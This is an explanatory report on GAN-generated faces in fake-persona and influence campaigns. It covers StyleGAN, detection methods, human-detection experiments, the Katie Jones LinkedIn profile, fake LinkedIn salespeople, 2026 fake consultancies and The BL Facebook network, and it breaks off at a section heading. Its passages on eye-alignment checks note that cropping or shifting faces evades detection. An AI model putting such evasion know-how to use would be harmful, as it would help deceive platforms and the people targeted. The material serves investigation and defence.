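# GAN-generated profile photos in disinformation and fake-persona campaigns after StyleGAN

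## What StyleGAN made possible and what had been forecast

A GAN face is a synthetic photograph of a person who does not exist. It is made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one produces convincing pictures. Computer scientists have made such faces since 2014, but the faces became realistic, free and easy to get only around the start of 2019, when the chip maker NVIDIA published a GAN called StyleGAN and a software engineer put its output on a public website. By March 2019, a computer-generated face was on the LinkedIn profile of an invented researcher called Katie Jones. Investigators later found many more on fake personas, which are invented people presented online as real, with a name, a photo and a life story. Some of these personas sold things, while others belonged to influence operations, which are organised efforts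 to sway an audience while hiding who is behind them.

Investigators can describe only the fake accounts they caught. They mostly judged the pictures by visible signs, so a "GAN face" is a photo that a competent observer judged to be GAN-generated. StyleGAN was the most likely source, but hardly anyone could prove it for a given picture.

### How a GAN makes a face

One of the two networks, the generator, computes an image from a list of random numbers. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is a real photograph. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photos and the generator's images, and the training software compares its estimates with the truth and adjusts the discriminator's internal settings to make the next estimates more accurate. The software then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator will rate its next images as more likely to be real. At first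 the generator's images are noise, and the discriminator easily separates them from the photos. After many millions of rounds, the images are good enough that it no longer can. The engineers then keep only the generator, which produces a different face for each new list of random numbers.

In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) redesigned the generator but kept the contest between generator and discriminator unchanged. Earlier generators took in random numbers only at the first layer. In StyleGAN, a small network first converts 512 random numbers into another 512, which then adjust the picture at each of 18 layers as it grows from 4 by 4 to 1024 by 1024 pixels. The coarsest layers control pose, face shape, general hairstyle and whether the person wears glasses. The middle layers control smaller features, such as whether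 the eyes are open, and the finest mostly set colour and texture. The generator also adds fresh random noise at every layer, which determines the placement of individual hairs, freckles and pores.

On a standard measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better, the team's previous design scored 8.04. Better tuning of that design had already lowered the score to 5.25, and StyleGAN reached 4.40. For training, the team collected 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr and used software to align and crop them to a common layout.

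Karras and colleagues also released the portraits, code and trained networks for free. Anyone who downloaded a trained network could skip the training, which had taken about a week on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

### A new face at every refresh

Running the code still took some skill and suitable hardware. Phillip Wang, a software engineer, removed that obstacle on 11 February 2019 with ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, which CNN described as a personal project. The page showed a single face, and reloading it brought up another. Wang wrote that he wanted to "raise some public awareness for this technology", as quoted in PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019). Later that month, Inverse's *'This Person Does Not Exist' Has Spawned a Host of A.I.-Powered Copycats* reported more than 4 million visits. The site became the preferred source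 of faces for people running sockpuppets, accounts with a false identity, according to *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) in 2025.

*The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns*, by Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa, explains that people who set up fake accounts ordinarily stole a picture from another user's profile, used a stock image or copied a photograph of a public figure from the web. All of these leave an original online, so a sceptical reader can run a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and may discover that the supposed activist is a stock-library model. A freshly generated face is attractive to operators because it has no earlier copy to find. An empty search result proves little, however, since plenty of genuine photos have no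 indexed copy either. In PetaPixel's *Meta Sees Sharp Rise in AI-Generated Fake Profile Photos* (2022), Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations at Facebook's parent company Meta, guessed that operators also had in mind that an invented person will never complain about a stolen photo.

Visitors to Wang's site could not request a particular kind of face, such as a woman of fifty or a man in uniform. They had to take the face that appeared or reload the page until they got a suitable one. The format also hardly varied. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces* that StyleGAN people appear from the neck up, whereas real profile photos tend to show more of the shoulders and upper body.

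The site also offered only one photo of each person, whereas real users accumulate holiday snaps and pictures taken by friends. Someone running the code could experiment further, but the coarse layers that set the pose also set the face shape, so turning the head was likely to make the face look like a different person's.

### Recognising an unedited GAN face

The most useful giveaway is the position of the eyes, a by-product of the cropping. Because software had aligned all the training portraits in the same way, the eyes sat at nearly the same two points in each. The discriminator could have distinguished images with eyes elsewhere from the real photos, so training pushed the generator towards those two points, and the eyes appear there in every unedited face.

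This is the basis of the eye-alignment check, which needs no special software. An investigator takes the profile photos of several suspect accounts, scales them to the same size, makes them partly transparent and lays them on top of each other. If the faces are GAN-generated, the hair, chins and backgrounds blur, but a single pair of eyes stays sharp in the middle. Ordinary photos blur all over. The 2022 PetaPixel article illustrates this with six fake profiles at 35% opacity. Farid averaged 400 faces from the second version of StyleGAN and, for comparison, 400 profile photos of his LinkedIn contacts. The eyes are almost perfectly focused in the StyleGAN average, while the LinkedIn average is nondescript.

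The check can also work on a single picture. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examined a persona whose face someone had pasted into a larger image. This had disturbed the usual signs, so the analysts re-centred the face and laid four random GAN faces over it. The eyes lined up almost exactly.

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, turned the overlay into a number. Face-recognition software locates the centre of each eye, L and R, in coordinates that run from 0 to 1 across the picture. The score is the distance of both eyes from where a GAN would put them:

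G = (‖L − L_GAN‖ + ‖R − R_GAN‖) / 2√2

The divisor keeps G between 0 and 1, and a picture with no detectable face, or with several, automatically gets 1. Yang and colleagues treated anything below 0.02 as a candidate. This threshold caught all of the 10,000 GAN faces they had obtained from a commercial vendor, and 99.4% of the pictures on 1,420 Twitter accounts that they had already judged to be using such faces. The second figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since fixed eye positions were one of the signs they had used to judge those accounts.

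In a random sample of 254,275 active Twitter accounts, 1,181 had pictures that scored below 0.02. Two annotators looked at each of these and agreed on only 113 as likely or highly likely GAN faces. On that conservative reading, about nine in ten matches were ordinary portraits that happened to have the same framing. One matching photo is therefore weak evidence, but six matching photos on accounts that also post the same messages are stronger evidence, because fewer than one account in two hundred matches by accident. That reasoning fails if somebody picked the six accounts because their photos looked alike.

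A match in eye position is also weak evidence of which GAN made the picture. The vendor in this study trained its own models on its own photographs, yet its faces have their eyes in the same place as the faces on Twitter.

The check also misses some generated faces, because anyone can crop, shift or rotate a face before uploading it. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) describes 440 Twitter pictures that a trained classifier flagged as fake but the eye score missed. The researchers inspected these pictures manually and rated 303 as definitely or very likely generated. They thought malicious accounts were probably evading the check on purpose. Farid describes a more robust technique, which tests how well a model built only from StyleGAN faces can reconstruct a given photo. It detects more than 99% of GAN faces and misclassifies about 1% of real ones. Neither approach works on faces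 from diffusion models, the later image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, because those faces have no common alignment.

Then there are the flaws that a careful reader can see without any overlay:

- Earrings may not match, or may melt into the ear. One LinkedIn headshot aroused the suspicion of the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta partly because the woman wore a single earring, as NPR (2022) reported. Her hair also vanished in places and then reappeared.
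- Glasses often have frames that fade into the skin or differ from one side to the other.
- Collars and hats take on shapes that no tailor would produce.
- Backgrounds dissolve into textures that correspond to no real place.
- The teeth and eyes sometimes face the camera when the rest of the head is turned away.

DFRLab attributed some of these to GANs' difficulty with manufactured objects that have to be symmetrical. Variety probably also played a part, since hats and street scenes differ from photo to photo far more than noses do.

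It is less clear how much protection the flaws gave. Yang and colleagues found clear defects in 60.1% of the pictures they annotated, so about 40% had nothing obviously wrong. The vendor's faces had none of the common defects. Yang and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which lay viewers could no longer tell GAN faces from real ones, and people scrolling past a thumbnail look much less closely than participants in an experiment.

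### What the forecasters expected

Ten months before StyleGAN, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), an assessment of how people might abuse AI. The report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, which meant by early 2023.

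*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) used synthetic faces as one of its two main examples of the pace of progress in AI. It printed four in a row, from papers published in 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017. The early faces are crude, but the report described the last, from a team led by Karras, as nearly indistinguishable from a photograph. It said that people could use synthetic images, text and audio to impersonate others online or to sway public opinion through social media.

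Their broader expectations rest on a few properties of software. A system that does a task cheaply can repeat it many times at little extra cost. AI researchers tend to publish their code, and others often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. So, unless defences improve, more people can carry out a given kind of attack, more often and against more targets. Attackers also have less need to trade the quality of their attacks against the number, so the typical attack should become more effective. And automation lets people distance themselves from their actions, which should make attacks harder to attribute.

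Brundage and colleagues did not intend their scenarios as definitive forecasts. They said some might prove technically impossible within five years, others might be possible but never happen, and people would surely invent abuses that nobody had listed. Their political scenarios include faked videos of state leaders and personalised disinformation in swing districts, but none depends on a profile photo. They also thought it was unclear how much political bots change opinions. This caution makes their account sensible and rather hard to refute, because it predicts a general direction of change with almost no numbers.

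Two years later, with StyleGAN in circulation, Tim Hwang (2020) was more sceptical. In *Deepfakes*, a primer for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, he asked what a disinformation campaign would gain from deepfakes, his term for any audio, images or video made with machine learning. Campaigns were doing well with "cheapfakes". In one, somebody had passed off a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman as a picture of the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982. A false caption costs nothing, while training a state-of-the-art model took expertise and several processors at a few thousand dollars each. Hwang added that realism does not decide whether a false story spreads.

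Hwang expected the costs to fall, and he cited ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com as an example of specialist technology turning into a simple app. But he thought a tool's popularity would limit its usefulness, because widespread use leaves many samples online that researchers can use to build a detector. In July 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published his fuller assessment. In it he concluded that defenders could keep crude, mass-produced deepfakes "largely at bay", and that the greater threat over time would come from technically sophisticated groups making tailored ones. Even those groups would have to contend with training time, scarce data and the need to avoid attribution.

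His point about cost is stronger for video than for portraits. Someone creating a fake persona could use a stolen photo instead of a GAN face, and by 2019 either took a few seconds to get. The choice between them therefore depends on what happens after the account goes live.

Applied to profile photos, the expectations of Brundage and colleagues come down to four claims that documented cases can test:

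- More kinds of people run fake personas than before, including some with little money or skill.
- They run them in larger numbers.
- A persona with a GAN face deceives more people, or survives longer, than one with a stolen photo.
- Investigators find it harder to establish who is behind the accounts.

Hwang's scepticism adds two:

- Operators gain little from GAN faces that they could not get from cruder pictures.
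- Detection holds the mass-produced faces in check, and the serious damage comes from custom-made fakes. A record that consists of accounts somebody caught will tend to favour the first half of this claim whether or not it is true.

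## Katie Jones and fake people on LinkedIn

In March 2019, a few weeks after ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com went online, a profile in the name of Katie Jones became active on LinkedIn. The photo showed a woman of about thirty with copper-coloured hair and blue-green eyes. According to the profile, she was a Russia and Eurasia fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and had degrees in Russian studies from the University of Michigan. Giles and colleagues, who describe the case in a 2019 report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, think it may be the first documented use of an AI-generated face in a fake-persona campaign.

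By early April, 52 people had accepted invitations to connect with her. They included a deputy assistant secretary of state, a senior aide to a senator, a former general who had been US defence attaché in Moscow, and Paul Winfree, an economist later considered for a seat on the Federal Reserve's board. Most of the 52 lived in the United States and worked on Russia, but her connections also included a public relations specialist in Las Vegas and the Moscow-based director of an American refrigeration company.

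Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the London think tank Chatham House, received an invitation too. He was already wary because he had recently been caught up in an unrelated espionage operation against critics of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. He reasoned that if Jones had really worked on Russia at CSIS for years, he ought to have heard of her. A reverse image search for her photo found nothing. When CSIS learned of the profile, it said she was probably a Russian troll and took no further action.

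Raphael Satter (2019) broke the story for the Associated Press on 13 June in *Spy used AI-generated face to connect with targets*. He checked Jones's claims and interviewed about 40 of the people who had connected with her. A CSIS spokesman told him that nobody of that name worked there, and the university could find no Katie Jones with those degrees. Satter also wrote to Jones through LinkedIn and at an AOL address, but got no reply. The profile disappeared shortly after the Associated Press asked LinkedIn for comment. The day before the report came out, a speaker at a conference in Riga had introduced the audience to GAN images and asked, rhetorically, whether someone could use fake faces for nefarious purposes.

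### What the evidence supports

The two denials establish that the biography was false, but the case for a GAN face depends on expert judgement. Mario Klingemann, a German artist who says he has reviewed tens of thousands of generated portraits, told Satter he was convinced. Hao Li, who directed a computer graphics laboratory at the University of Southern California, pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek. Their judgements and the empty image search are good grounds for calling the picture a GAN face. StyleGAN is the obvious candidate given the date, but nobody traced the picture to a particular program.

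The evidence of espionage is thinner, although the headline on Satter's story calls Jones a spy. Experts who reviewed the profile's activity found it typical of spying on LinkedIn. One of them, Jonas Parello-Plesner, a think-tank programme director whom spies had approached through the site several years earlier, thought it looked like a state-run operation. William Evanina, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, accused China of spying on LinkedIn on a "mass scale", but he was speaking about the site in general, and CSIS had guessed that Russia was behind the profile. Nobody identified the operator, and all of these suspicions were inferred from the sort of people the operator approached and from what spies had done before.

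Nor did any of the contacts whom Satter interviewed report a direct message from Jones. That leaves about a dozen people whom he did not interview, and someone who had been corresponding with a suspected spy might prefer not to mention it. Still, the silence is odd if the aim was to recruit sources. Giles and colleagues list five possible purposes:

- to become a trusted contact of important people and later send them malicious software
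- to get onto mailing lists for events, and so gain access to them
- to map who knows whom in a field of policy research
- to test whether such a profile would convince people and whether anyone would detect it
- to amuse whoever created it.

They think it unlikely that Jones existed to lend credibility to another fake profile among her contacts, because the Associated Press had gone to great lengths to trace all of those contacts. They also note that the invitations seem to have stopped before anyone became suspicious, so the operator may have already finished. Mapping a network, running a test and playing a joke can all succeed without sending any messages. The lack of messages therefore slightly favours those explanations, although an operator who meant to write later may have lost interest or become frightened.

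### What the face contributed

Many of the contacts told Satter that they routinely accept invitations from people they do not recognise. Winfree said he accepted every request, usually by approving the whole backlog when he happened to log in. Lionel Fatton, who teaches East Asian affairs at Webster University in Geneva, remembered hesitating and then wondering what harm it could do. Parello-Plesner said the harm is that a connection invites a private conversation and serves as an endorsement, since other users see it and lower their guard.

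A US Army officer told the investigators that he had connected with Jones "because she was hot", so a stolen photograph of an attractive woman would presumably have persuaded him too.

Giles and colleagues attribute much of the profile's success to LinkedIn. The site encourages people to network with strangers, and it let users claim any employer or degree without verifying the claim. It also allowed up to 30,000 connections, against Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends. Spies were exploiting these features before StyleGAN existed, as Parello-Plesner's experience illustrates. In May 2019 a US court sentenced Kevin Mallory, a retired CIA officer, to 20 years in prison for passing secrets to Beijing. A Chinese agent posing as a recruiter had first contacted him on LinkedIn.

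The GAN face protected the profile against reverse image search, so Satter had to ask image experts about the picture. But the protection was of limited use, because an enquiry to CSIS could show that the biography was false. Giles and colleagues even count the absence of other copies of the photo as a key sign that something was unusual about it.

### Experiments on telling GAN faces from photographs

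The contacts may not have looked closely at the picture. Much of the later research on whether looking closely helps people spot a fake builds on three experiments that Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, and Hany Farid published in 2022, using faces from StyleGAN2.

In the first experiment of *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 315 people classified faces from a set of 128 as real or generated and were right 48.2% of the time, no better than chance. They did worst on white faces, probably because the generator was trained on more photos of white people. In the third experiment, 223 people rated the trustworthiness of faces from 1 to 7, and the generated ones scored 7.7% higher on average. If the typical rating was near the middle of the scale, that is about a third of a point, a small advantage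 for a fake persona.

In the second experiment, Nightingale and Farid taught people about common flaws and told them after each face whether they were right. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that this improved accuracy by about 10%.

Gray and colleagues ran a larger study with 664 participants and faces from StyleGAN3, a still later version. Of the participants, 283 were super-recognisers, people who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. Some participants saw one face at a time, for up to ten seconds, and said whether it was real. Others saw a real face beside a generated one and picked the fake. Separate groups did the same tasks after about five minutes of training. They saw examples of flaws in generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth,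 and practised on ten faces with feedback.

| Task | Training | Super-recognisers | Typical participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces spotted, one face at a time | None | 41% | 31% |
| Generated faces spotted, one face at a time | About 5 minutes | 64% | 51% |
| Fake correctly picked from a pair | None | 54% | 42% |
| Fake correctly picked from a pair | About 5 minutes | 64% | 48% |

The percentages for single faces need some care, because people can spot more fakes simply by calling more faces fake. To separate this from real skill, Gray and colleagues calculated a standard measure of sensitivity:

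d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of generated faces that a participant calls fake, and F is the share of real photographs that they call fake. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores zero on average. Typical participants without training averaged −0.49, so they called real photographs fake more often than generated ones. Typical participants with training averaged −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Super-recognisers averaged 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it.

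Five minutes of instruction stopped ordinary people from being systematically wrong, but it did not enable them to tell generated faces from real ones. Training did help super-recognisers, though even they missed about a third of the generated faces. A platform could conceivably employ some of them as reviewers.

These results probably overstate how hard the Jones photo was to recognise. The researchers excluded faces with glasses or hats and pictures with a second person in the background, all of which GANs often get wrong. The photo is also older than StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, and experts could point to several flaws in it.

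Participants did better in a study by Sulimani and colleagues. The 54 participants classified about 65% of faces correctly, whether real or generated, even though the researchers had removed the hair and background and turned the pictures grey. Two-thirds of them mentioned skin texture or other surface details as a clue. The generated faces came from Generated Photos, a website that offers made-to-order portraits, and the real ones came from a research database. Participants had also seen every face twice in earlier parts of the experiment, which may have helped. It seems, then, that people can sometimes tell GAN faces from photographs, but their success depends on which generator made the fakes and which photographs the researchers chose for comparison.

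None of these participants had to decide whether to accept an invitation, but an experiment by Mink and colleagues came closer to that situation. Goldstein and DiResta (2022) report in *This salesperson does not exist* that participants in the experiment found social media accounts with generated photos trustworthy and said they would probably accept a LinkedIn connection from them. That fits the Jones case, though people like Winfree would have accepted her invitation with any photo or none.

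### Salespeople who did not exist

In their own study, Goldstein and DiResta found GAN-generated faces on LinkedIn accounts that were looking for customers. Political operators had already been using such faces in bulk since 2019.

On 13 December 2021, one of the two researchers received a sales pitch from Keenan Ramsey, supposedly a sales representative at RingCentral, which sells cloud-based communications services. Ramsey's portrait was the one with a single earring and vanishing hair. The researchers found the same face on a different background at Generated Photos, the probable source of the picture. A few days later, a real RingCentral employee followed up on Ramsey's message, so the pitch was connected to the company in some way, whether or not the company knew how its leads were generated. RingCentral told the NPR journalist Shannon Bond that it had no record of Ramsey, and New York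 University had no record of the degree on her profile.

Goldstein and DiResta then looked for similar accounts. RingCentral's staff page on LinkedIn listed dozens more salespeople with suspicious portraits, and in 15 of these the eyes lined up as they do in unedited GAN faces. Some of the profiles that LinkedIn recommended beside these, under "People Also Viewed", also had GAN faces but named different employers. The researchers went to those employers' staff pages, found more suspicious accounts, and repeated the process. They also searched Google for firms that sell automated outreach on LinkedIn and found one that advertised "AI-generated avatars".

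The investigators stopped at 1,003 accounts, which listed at least 63 current employers and more than 250 universities. New York University appeared on 53 profiles. The accounts had joined LinkedIn groups and liked more than 60,000 different posts, presumably to seem like real users and to reach more of them. Some had apparently worked for several clients in turn, with the operators changing the listed employer each time.

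As a check, Goldstein and DiResta sent 975 of the portraits to Sensity, a company with software for detecting generated images. The software gave 968 of them a probability above 90% of being GAN-generated and attributed the overwhelming majority to StyleGAN2. Goldstein and DiResta could not audit the software, but its results agree with their own assessment, and the evidence for a particular generator is much stronger here than it was for Jones.

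The total is a poor measure of how common such accounts were. The researchers picked out faces by eye, so they would have missed the more convincing fakes, and LinkedIn prevented them from opening some profiles. They were still finding new examples when they stopped. LinkedIn has since removed almost all of the accounts they listed.

The commercial motive suggests that GAN faces can be useful without fooling anyone very thoroughly. LinkedIn may limit how many messages one account can send, or charge for messages to strangers, so a firm with fifty invented salespeople can contact far more people than a firm with one real salesperson. Each invented salesperson needs a different face, and a generator can supply as many as the firm wants. The study did not measure whether the personas brought in more sales than real staff would have, or whether stolen photos would have worked as well. It does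 show that the technique had spread from suspected espionage to routine marketing within three years, roughly as the 2018 forecasters expected of cheap software.

### The fake consultancies of 2026

Seven years after Katie Jones, American investigators described a recruitment operation with much firmer evidence of its purpose. On 10 June 2026, the US Justice Department announced that federal authorities had seized 13 domains, which it linked to suspected Chinese agents. According to the FBI's affidavit, the operators had been setting up websites for fake consulting companies since November 2023. They advertised for a "Senior Analyst" or an "International Affairs Consultant" on LinkedIn, Upwork and other hiring sites, and sought current and former government employees, especially people with security clearances. They could wait for applications instead of sending invitations, as Jones's operator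 had to. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) points out that federal layoffs over the previous year had given them a larger pool of job-seekers.

Recruits wrote research reports for relatively large fees, and the supposed consultants pressed them for "insider" information. Lybrand's *FBI seizes over a dozen websites* reports that the affidavit lists seven recruits without naming them. The reports covered subjects including Iran and US-China relations. It is unclear whether any of the recruits handed over classified material. The FBI believes the people running the sites, all overseas, were working "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government. They have denied that any foreign government was involved.

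The operators used AI-generated photographs, among other methods, to make the companies look real. They also used aliases, invented personas and stolen identities, and copied text and pictures from genuine companies abroad. One site carried testimonials from characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*, including Ron Burgundy. This carelessness suggests that the operation did not depend on the quality of its portraits.

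The Justice Department did not say what type of image generator the operators used. Diffusion models were widely available by November 2023, so the photographs may not have been made with a GAN.

The FBI learned of the sites from people who had dealt with the supposed consultants and reported them. In *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, Dan Wierzbicki, a counterintelligence official at the FBI's Washington field office, told Tucker (2026) that these people had found it odd to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online payment system.

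## The Epoch Times-linked network removed by Facebook in December 2019

By December 2019, the people promoting a media outlet, The BL ("The Beauty of Life"), had put generated faces on dozens, perhaps hundreds, of fake Facebook accounts. The earlier Katie Jones persona was a single profile with 52 connections. Facebook removed the whole BL network on 20 December. DFRLab (2019) and Graphika had studied part of the network before its removal and knew of no earlier large-scale use of generated faces.

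The BL published articles and videos in several languages and had an office in Middletown, New York. It promised readers the most beautiful aspects of life, but its English edition was fervently pro-Trump and sometimes spread conspiracy theories about his opponents. Many of its staff had worked for The Epoch Times, a newspaper that Chinese-American followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement founded in 2000. The Epoch Times had been one of the biggest buyers of pro-Trump ads on Facebook until the summer of 2019, when Facebook banned it from advertising for breaking its rules on political ads. The BL stopped running ads around then. Most of the fake accounts that reporters first found dated from June to October of that year, so the accounts may have partly replaced paid promotion.

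### How Snopes exposed the accounts

According to the fact-checking site Snopes (2020), its reporter Jordan Liles became suspicious of The BL because an outlet about the beauty of life was "100% political". By midnight, Liles and two colleagues had traced several of The BL's staff to The Epoch Times and some of its network infrastructure to a company called Epoch Times Vietnam. On 11 October, Snopes (2019) reported that The BL had at least 82 Facebook pages and groups with more than 28 million followers. The BL seems to have bought or taken over some of these. One Chinese-language page with over 800,000 followers had mainly posted sultry pictures of women until 2017.

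A month later, Snopes' *How a Pro-Trump Network Is Building a Fake Empire on Facebook* (2019) listed more than 300 fake profiles, many of which ran pro-Trump groups. The reporters had found the groups by starting from The BL's official pages, looking for shared administrators, and following Facebook's recommendations. Sarah Thompson, who researches influence on social media, had independently listed about 275 profiles in SecJuice's *The Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior of TheBL network on Facebook*, about 25 of which seemed to belong to real people.

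The fake profiles on Snopes's list were carelessly made. Many used photos from the free stock library Unsplash, and two differently named men shared one portrait. Three administrators of the same group used photos of the actors Glenn Close, Helen Mirren and Julie Walters. The web address of the profile for a supposed American called Robert Henry still contained "duc.liem.77", probably the name of the account's earlier Vietnamese owner. When Snopes messaged another profile, supposedly of someone in Arizona, the person running it replied that they were in India, and later changed the answer to Kenya.

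By 13 December, 282 of the 315 fake profiles that Snopes had identified were gone, but its reporters had found at least 400 new ones. Snopes' *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019) reported that the replacements had generated faces. The switch therefore seems to have happened within about a month of the second report, although Snopes could have overlooked some earlier GAN faces. Snopes (2020) described how the operators adapted to each exposure, moving from stolen pictures to stock photos and then to generated faces. Reverse image search could not trace the new pictures, but the accounts still promoted the same outlet in the same groups.

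### What Facebook removed

Facebook took down 610 Facebook accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts, and banned The BL. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, reported in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* that about 55 million accounts followed at least one of the pages, the vast majority of them outside the United States. About 381,500 accounts had joined at least one of the groups, and 92,000 followed the Instagram accounts. The network had spent just under $9.5 million on advertising, including ads from both its genuine and fake accounts.

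The same notice covered a second network of 39 accounts and 344 pages, which Facebook linked to an advertising agency and the government in Georgia. That network was not connected to The BL, and Gleicher mentioned AI-generated photos only when describing The BL's accounts.

Twitter suspended about 700 accounts from Vietnam on the same day, for spam and for being fake. It had found no links to a government, according to *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*, a CNN story on KVIA's site.

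### What the fake people were for

Graphika and DFRLab called the network a "Fake Face Swarm" in the title of their joint report, *#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, 2019). Most of the fake accounts they examined helped maintain a cluster of more than 80 pro-Trump groups and pages. The groups had names such as "America Needs President Trump" and appeared to be run by enthusiastic American voters, but many were managed partly or mostly by people in Vietnam.

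Snopes had watched several of these groups from their first days. After a group appeared, a real member of The BL's staff, often the video presenter Matt Tullar, would join and become an administrator. Many fake profiles then joined. Some also became administrators, while the others increased the membership figures and liked posts. DFRLab found that the operators had created some of the accounts in batches, a few minutes apart.

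A post at the top of a group might show Ivanka Trump and ask members to type "beautiful" underneath, which raised the group's engagement. The fake accounts shared articles from The BL and a few from The Epoch Times. Some of them used Postcron, a tool that publishes posts automatically. In one group, a fake administrator with a stock photo told members that they could share posts only from The BL's pages, and blamed the restriction on Facebook's campaign against fake news. When a group did well, the operators usually removed any obvious link to The BL.

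The operators' casual use of film stars' photos suggests that they had trouble finding enough different portraits or did not care much about them. A face generator gave them enough portraits, as it later did for the salespeople on LinkedIn. Otherwise, the GAN faces simply filled the profile picture slot, as stock photos had before.

The network could work even if people did not trust its personas very much. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies online misinformation, told Snopes that the accounts existed to make the content look real, rather than to look real themselves. He thought a "slipshod operation" could still do that effectively. The Katie Jones persona, in contrast, could work only if specialists accepted it as a real person.

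### How many GAN faces there were

Gleicher wrote that "some" of the accounts had AI-generated photos. DFRLab put the number in the dozens, while Wired's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019) reported that the researchers had found 18 images. Neither explained the difference, but the figures may be compatible, since DFRLab counted accounts, Wired counted images, and The BL had previously used the same stock photo on more than one account.

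The researchers also saw only the part of the network that Facebook had shown them before the removal. Eighteen generated faces among 610 accounts would be about 3%, but this is at best a rough minimum, because the accounts they did not see may have had many more. If all 400 new profiles on Snopes's list had generated faces and were still online a week later, they would have made up about two-thirds of the total. However, Snopes did not say that it had checked every picture, and Facebook's automated systems were deleting accounts throughout. The published counts are therefore consistent with generated faces on anywhere from a few per cent to a majority of the accounts.

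Good Morning America reported in *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist* that dozens of "more than 900 accounts" had GAN-generated faces. This understates the share, because the 900 includes 245 pages and groups.

The evidence for individual faces is better. In the profile photo of Alfonzo Macias, an administrator of one of the groups, the two sides of his glasses didn't match and the background was poorly defined. The glasses are the stronger sign, because ordinary portraits often have blurred backgrounds. Nimmo and colleagues sent the picture to specialists at the University of Naples Federico II, who were 99.9% certain that a GAN had made it. For another persona, Mary Keen, the researchers pointed to inconsistencies in the neckline, background and colour compression.

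StyleGAN is a reasonable guess for the program that made the photos, as it was for Jones, but none of this evidence identifies the program. Good Morning America said that the photos came from ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com and attributed this to Facebook's investigation, but Gleicher's notice does not say where they came from. According to KVIA, Graphika and DFRLab could not determine whether the operators had taken the faces from public websites or generated their own.

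### Whether the faces protected the network

In *Pro-Trump media outlet used artificial intelligence to create fake people, Facebook says*, Gleicher told Collins (2019) that a generated photo "doesn't actually help" the operators. He said Facebook had detected the accounts through their fake behaviour, and that profiles with generated photos were more likely to set off its automatic detection.

The first part of this is convincing. Creating accounts in batches, sharing administrators and posting links to one outlet leave traces that remain when the operators change the photos. Snopes had no access to Facebook's internal data, but it found 400 replacements within about a month of their first appearance. The operators also made mistakes that no photo could have hidden. The account of one moderator, Ellen Dancey, had a generated photo of a man, and its only post to its profile page read "Hello,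 wellcom to my face book."

There is less support for the claim that GAN faces made detection more likely. Facebook did not publish detection rates by type of profile photo. Nimmo and colleagues said at the time that researchers still needed reliable ways to identify GAN-generated pictures at scale, so that platforms could automate detection. Facebook had not publicly described a reliable method, if it had one. Ivan Braun, who created Generated Photos, told Good Morning America that a profile picture copied from Google could get an account blocked immediately, whereas with generated photos it was "a little different". He had a product to promote, but his claim is plausible because a newly generated face has no earlier copy to match.

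The dates do not show whether GAN faces helped accounts stay online longer. Most of the older profiles on Snopes's list disappeared within a month, and the accounts with GAN faces were still running on 13 December. But Snopes had published the names of the older profiles, and the newer accounts had been online for only a few weeks at most. Finding out would require comparing similar accounts from the same period with different photos, and nobody has published such a comparison for this network.

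How long a single account survived may not have mattered much. On 22 November, after Facebook or its automated systems had deleted all the fake administrators of one group, Tullar was the only administrator left. By the next day, seven new administrators had joined him. Facebook had removed only one of the 103 groups on Snopes's November list by mid-December, so the operators could keep adding administrators to the rest.

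Although the misconduct was visible, Facebook did not announce the removal until ten weeks after Snopes's first report. Snopes (2019) complained that Facebook employees had opened nearly all of its messages hundreds of times but had replied only once, to say that they were reviewing the information. Gleicher told Collins that Facebook needed time to find the whole network. That is a fair reason for some delay, because a partial removal warns the operators, but Facebook had in effect been allowing partial removals for weeks.

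The size of the audience is also weak evidence of how much the GAN faces helped. The BL already had 28 million followers in October, when its known fake accounts mostly used stock photos, and it had also paid for advertising and acquired existing pages. Facebook could see more of the network than Snopes could, and its removal included a set of Vietnamese pages and accounts, so the later figure of 55 million does not mean that the audience doubled in ten weeks. The groups, where the fake personas mostly operated, had fewer than 1% as many members as the pages had followers, and some of those members were fake.

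### Facebook's attribution and the denial

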